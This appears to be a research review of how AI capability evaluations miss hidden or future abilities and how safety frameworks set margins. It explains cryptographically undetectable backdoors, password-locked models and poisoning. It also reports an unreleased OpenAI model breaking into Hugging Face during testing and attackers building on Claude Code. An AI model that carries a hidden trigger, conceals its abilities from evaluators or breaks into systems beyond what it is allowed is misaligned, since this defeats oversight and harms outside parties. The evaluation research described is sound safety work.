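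The two base models also tended to improve on different problems. The correlation between their gains was only 0.25, so an evaluator can't label a problem "about to become easy" without naming the model. Duan left out problems that the base model never solved, so the figures don't show how well these signals work for jumps from zero.

### Information, sampling and computation

A test may find nothing because the missing piece is not in the model. A model can't supply the entries of a codebook or the contents of a classified file if it has never been given them. No test of the model alone can overcome this lack of information.

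A sampling limit applies when the model has the ability but shows it too rarely for the evaluator to see, as with the problems that base models solved only after hundreds of attempts.

A computation limit applies when the model shows the ability reliably, but only on inputs that no efficient search can find. Suppose a model writes a working exploit whenever its prompt contains one particular string of 128 bits. Anyone who has the string can get the exploit in a single attempt, but sampling more answers to ordinary prompts won't reveal the ability. Trying a billion strings per second for the age of the universe would give about one chance in 800 billion of finding the right one.

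### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can deliberately create a computation limit. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier is accurate on every test the bank runs, but the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the amount requested.

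One construction uses digital signatures. A private key produces signatures and a public key checks them, and forging a signature without the private key takes an infeasible amount of computation. The company adds a check to the classifier. If the fine details of an application encode a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves as before. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

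This works for any classifier, as long as the bank can only submit inputs and read outputs. A bank that could inspect the weights might notice the added check. But for two simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone with the weights and the training data can't efficiently detect the backdoor. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as most of modern cryptography does.

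Further training may not help, either. The backdoors based on signatures can survive it, while for the stronger kind the question is open.

The theorem rules out an efficient test that could certify any model from an untrusted trainer as free of hidden behaviour. This worst-case result doesn't predict what ordinary training will produce. It requires someone who deliberately plants the behaviour and keeps a private key, and it covers classifiers, not language models that write exploits. An ability that develops through ordinary training has no such key, so a better prompt or a few examples may bring it out.

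Cruder ways of hiding an ability are much easier to undo or detect. Fine-tuning on a single good solution often unlocked the password-locked models. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through corrupted training data would probably be detectable, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

### Supplying a missing step

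An evaluator can learn more by intervening, for example by doing a blocked step for the model, as in the eleven-step example. This requires a worked solution to the task. The evaluator starts the model from the state the solution has reached at a given point and checks whether the model can finish the task. *SUPER* (2024) builds tests this way from experts' solutions to tasks that involve running the code behind research papers.

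Without such a test, an evaluator may blame a failure on the wrong ability. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), on AI agents for security work, describes a task on which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing something from an earlier step, when usually it had not got far enough to have anything to reuse.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) estimates very low success rates with a milestone method, which divides a task into stages, starts the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already completed, and multiplies the stages' success rates. If an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average. A hundred full attempts would almost certainly produce no successes, while a hundred attempts at each stage would produce about ten successes per stage.

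Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete (*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, 2024). The method worked well when a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the planned order. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and on seven of the ten tasks the real success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval. The agents found routes the milestones didn't cover. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a natural order, so the error is likely to be larger on open-ended tasks.

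A record of nothing but failures is also easy to overinterpret, because an agent that keeps trying might still succeed. On one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, at 97.5% confidence, each model's forty failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 8.8% at every milestone.

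If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all four milestones in a row, which at that rate happens about once in 16,600 tries. The record then guarantees a risk below 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes, and the record guarantees this for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on two assumptions that the forty failures can't confirm: there is no other route to the goal, and continuing from a prepared state is no harder than continuing after reaching that state unaided.

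Supplied-step tests have shorter runs, but they require expert time because someone has to solve the task and prepare each starting point. They are least useful for tasks that no expert can yet solve.

### Counting the expert's help

For milestones that an agent never passes, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needs. At each step, the model suggests several next actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives them. An expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking suggestion number i costs

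log₂(i × (i + 1)) bits,

which is 1 bit for the top suggestion, 2.6 for the second and 6.8 for the tenth. The method adds up the bits and converts the total into an estimated probability of success without help, halving it for every bit.

The measure gives partial credit without predefined milestones, and the expert can steer the model into behaviour it would rarely show unaided. But every step adds at least one bit to the score, even if nearly any action would do. A task with twenty trivial steps therefore scores at least 20 bits, which corresponds to an estimated success rate of about one in a million. A task with two hard steps, each requiring the 32nd suggestion, gets almost the same score.

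When Højmark and colleagues tested the method, its estimates were too low on every task and had little correlation with the real success rates. A correct estimate depends on how likely the model is to choose a useful action by itself, and the position of one suggestion in a list doesn't show that. The expert also has to review several suggestions at every step, which makes the method too slow for long tasks or frequent testing. Its results are better evidence that a model can finish a task with this kind of help than of how often it would finish alone.

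### Small trial runs

The most direct way to test whether further training would cause a jump is to train a copy of the model on a small budget, using good examples or an automatic checker, and then test it on new tasks. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning this way to forecast when larger models would begin to improve. A failure is more informative if the evaluator repeats the trial with several random seeds and more than one training method.

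A short trial can hide a large difference. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compares copies of Llama-3.2-3B trained on reasoning written either as a conversation or as a monologue. After 70 steps of reinforcement learning, the conversation version was right 11% of the time and the monologue version 5%. By step 150, the figures were 40% and about 18%, and the gap had grown from 6 points to about 22. In the DELTA experiments, a trial that stopped during the long plateau would have looked like a complete failure.

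Short trials remain common because training is expensive. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a 20-step trial with one random seed. It was too short to measure any gain from reinforcement learning, so the researchers asked only whether one model's two-point lead over another would last. The comparisons by Kang and colleagues took more than a million GPU-hours. Testing one model takes far less, but a developer would still have to repeat the trial for each ability.

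Evaluators can sometimes predict which problems a new training run will improve by using a model that someone else has already trained from the same base model. In Duan's experiments, a single existing trained model was a better predictor than the best signal from the base model for 17 of the 18 runs. Its average correlation was 0.52, against 0.36 for the base-model signal, with one base model, and 0.34 against 0.17 with the other. The method needs only a few dozen attempts per problem from the base model and the trained one. It doesn't work if nobody has trained the base model further, which is usually the case when a developer has just finished pre-training a new system.

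### Comparing the routes

In the table, an "untouched" model is one that the evaluator tests without further training, new tools or help with any step.

| Route | Can the untouched model show it? | Which intervention can? | What would an evaluator still miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training | Sometimes, if the test compares right and wrong answers or uses an easier question format | Fine-tuning small or early models on the task | Abilities nobody thought to test, and thresholds that move when the data or architecture changes |
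| Sudden learning during training | Rarely from its outputs, but internal precursors can give warning when researchers know the mechanism | Training small models in which the ability appears sooner | Abilities whose mechanism nobody has studied |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Only partly, since a low score doesn't show how many examples the model needs | A short fine-tuning run on good examples | Abilities that need more or better examples than the evaluator has |
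| Reinforcement learning, rare successes | Often, with enough attempts at each problem | A short run with an accurate checker | Success rates too low to sample, and how far the score will rise |
| Reinforcement learning, no observed successes | Partly, through scores on single steps and short chains | A trial run with partial credit or easier practice problems | Jumps after a long plateau, or with a mix of problems nobody tried |
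| New tools and scaffolds | Only on steps that don't need them | Supplying the result of the blocked step, or adding a similar tool | Tools nobody has built, and routes missing from the worked solution |
| Longer runs | Partly, if partial credit is still rising when the run ends | One long run with a much larger budget | Successes that need more than the largest budget tested |
| Restricted assets | Only on steps that don't need the asset | Supplying a realistic substitute | What the real asset would add |

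## How safety assessments allow for unforeseen gains

A developer usually tests a model before release, and people then use it for months or years with tools, prompts and budgets that the developer never tried. The test therefore has to support a claim about what the same model will do after outsiders improve the system around it. METR points out that the developer may also improve the model before the next round of tests, and reckless or malicious outsiders could do the same if they stole the weights.

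Assessors have three ways to allow for such gains. They can work hard to bring out a model's abilities before they score it. They can act at a score below the one they consider dangerous, which leaves a safety margin. They can also repeat the tests after a set time or a set increase in training compute. All three help to satisfy one condition:

measured score + ability the test missed + gains before the next test < danger level.

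Better elicitation means that the test misses less, and more frequent testing leaves less time for gains. The margin has to cover whatever remains.

### Choosing the size of a margin

Suppose an assessor considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at a certain attack at least 50% of the time, and the model's measured success rate is 20%, which leaves a margin of 30 points. If a better scaffold later adds 10 points, the model reaches 30% and the assessment still holds. If it adds 40 points, the model reaches 60% and the assessment was wrong.

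Retesting helps if the 40 points come gradually, because a test halfway through would show 40%. It helps much less if one new tool adds them all at once, since the next test would reveal the danger only after people had started using the tool.

Assessors can choose a margin by looking at past gains. In METR's 2024 measurements, post-training added 26 points to GPT-4's score and better scaffolds added another 8. A margin of 30 points would have covered either gain, but not both together.

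An allowance based on the average past gain covers ordinary improvement but can miss rare jumps. Suppose 19 of 20 abilities gained 5 points after release and one gained 65. The average gain is 8 points, so an allowance of three times the average, or 24 points, covers 19 of the abilities but falls 41 points short for the other. An allowance based on the largest past gain works better, but only if the record already includes a jump. Even if 20 past gains include no jump, jumps could still occur in up to 14% of cases (the 95% upper confidence limit).

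A score of zero can be the most misleading result, even though it seems to leave the largest margin. In this example the margin is 50 points, but supplying the missing tool in the eleven-step task added 57 points, and Singer and colleagues' command layer added 85 points to a score of under 10%.

Small gains near zero can also make later gains look less likely than they are. In the ten-step example, the first improvement per step adds half a percentage point to success on the whole task, while the last improvement, which is the same size, adds 24 points. An assessor who saw only the first improvement would choose far too small a margin for the last.

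### What companies and the EU code require

The main company frameworks and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with later capability gains, some in more detail than others.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability that could cause severe harm. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, along with the best scaffolds available, to try to approximate what a capable adversary could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

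The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, sets a similar minimum. Signatories must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are expected to have. OpenAI (2026) explains how it meets the code in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, but calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also provides for tests with scaffolds like those that people will probably build around the model.

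Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) is less specific about methods. Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk and gives capability evaluations as an example.

The EU code is the most explicit about margins. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin for capabilities the tests failed to elicit and for improvements after the assessment, but the code doesn't say how large the margin should be. DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level it considers critical. The gap is meant to be wide enough that a model below the alert threshold in one round of tests won't reach the critical level before the next.

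Anthropic's policy has no fixed numerical margin. The company says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on written arguments about risk. One of its thresholds allows for forecasts, since Anthropic treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain.

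Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it uses a model internally and decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

Neither of these extra triggers applies when outsiders improve a model that Anthropic has already released. Each Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, but only up to a date that can be 30 days before publication. A scaffold that appeared just after that date could therefore go without a published assessment for about seven months, although Anthropic can respond sooner.

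Under the EU code, signatories also generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, run-time compute or new tools. Triggers based on tools and run-time compute are better suited to unforeseen capability jumps than triggers based on training compute, which stays the same when someone builds a better scaffold.

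### The numerical rules that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for using 1% of compute for elicitation, a sixfold buffer, and new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation, so tripling both computation and algorithmic efficiency increases it ninefold.

Together, the buffer and the retesting rule left a margin. If a test showed that a dangerous ability was at least a factor of six away, the model could grow fourfold before the next test and still be at least a factor of 1.5 short of it.

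A review in October 2024 found that Anthropic's tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). The company's techniques couldn't produce confident predictions of that kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Later research supports its caution, since none of Snell and colleagues' forecasts reached six times ahead in training compute.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". That was a reasonable argument about gradual gains, but Anthropic was assuming that the jumps for which a buffer is most needed would not happen. By contrast, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

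The 2024 review also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. One round had finished three days late because the teams wanted to improve their elicitation. Anthropic concluded that testing every three months encouraged frequent rather than thorough evaluations.

Anthropic therefore extended the time limit to six months in October 2024 and kept the fourfold compute trigger. It replaced the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer with general requirements that testers match the efforts expected of potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect the results. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy and introduced the Risk Reports.

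The rewrite also changed what happens after an unfavorable assessment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't.

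DeepMind changed its testing schedule in a similar way. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, it aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions instead allow it to test more often, or lower the alert threshold, if progress speeds up.

The flexible rules avoid false precision and leave more time for good tests. But they depend on someone noticing that a model has become more capable, and an unforeseen jump is hard to notice. A fixed date triggers a new test even when nobody suspects that anything has changed.

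### When a developer underestimates its own model

During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might have revealed that the estimate was too low.

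In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reported preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. OpenAI concluded that, "with the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating therefore covers what Astra can do with suitable tools, not just what it can do unaided.

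OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. It also introduced monitoring that checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and is now mandatory during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model.

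A monitoring rule that covers a whole class of models is safer than one that depends on a separate estimate for each, because a model is monitored even if its assessment missed an ability. OpenAI must still recognise which models are as capable as Sol. Monitoring also works best on a developer's own computers, so it does little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Testing for an actor with given resources

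No assessor can try every possible scaffold or an unlimited token budget. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest asking a narrower question than what a model can do at most: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" The EU code's requirement to match likely misusers is a step towards this, as was OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, for which it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars.

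To apply the standard, an assessor first describes the actor, such as a small group with $1,000 for computation and three months to work. AISI's security runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so this group could afford around a hundred. Stopping each run at 2.5 million tokens would test for a weaker actor. The assessor would also have to give the model the scaffolds that the group could find or build in three months.

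This makes the claim easier to check, since a critic can object that the group would have more money or better tools. It also gives a reason to stop testing at some point. But a group's resources are a poor guide to what it can use. Goemans and colleagues note that once someone knows how to build a scaffold, the method spreads freely, so a group with $1,000 may benefit from work that cost someone else millions.

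They also acknowledge a more basic objection, that developers may be unable to foresee everything later users could get a model to do. There are many users, and they try unusual combinations and sometimes have data the developer has never seen. In late 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code.

Goemans and colleagues propose testing released models again whenever a new technique appears. Developers would watch agent leaderboards, code repositories, research papers and social media, and share information about threats with other organisations. This would shorten the delay that comes with testing only every six months. However, developers would miss techniques that their inventors keep secret, and they can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

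Forecasts could help developers prepare for a technique before it appears. Goemans and colleagues consider them most promising for extra computation at run time, where researchers have begun to find regular trends. They are less hopeful about forecasting the effects of scaffolds, and least hopeful about forecasting those of restricted assets. They think it is still difficult for developers to base important safety decisions on such forecasts.

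The model itself may still limit what any scaffold can achieve, and Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive systems used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that testing strong models carefully is not enough, because as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the frontier stays where it is.

### The cost of very wide margins

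A safety margin wide enough to cover every possible jump in capability would also stop harmless models. Suppose a hundred models all score zero on a task that becomes dangerous at 50%, and two of them would pass 50% once someone built the right tool. Because all the models have the same score, no margin can separate those two from the 98 that would stay harmless. A margin of 30 points would clear all hundred, and a margin of more than 50 points would stop them all.

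When Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024, it warned that they could miss new risks but could also be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". Its first policy had required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had originally chosen, didn't justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led to further tests and faster preparation instead.

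Too much caution by one company could also do wider harm. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, it depends on how competitors would respond, and it doesn't make a narrow margin any safer.

A false alarm about a capability jump is disruptive if it blocks a release, but may do little harm if it only adds a few days of testing. A wide safety margin is therefore easier to defend if crossing it leads first to more capability elicitation, closer monitoring or limited access.

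Assessors can also apply the margin to a more informative score, such as the success rate after they supply the result of a blocked step. In the eleven-step task, both models score zero without the tool, but when given that result, the stronger model finishes 60% of attempts and the weaker one 0.1%. If the danger threshold is 50%, assessors using a 30-point margin would then stop the stronger model and clear the weaker one. They can use this score only if they know which step is blocked.
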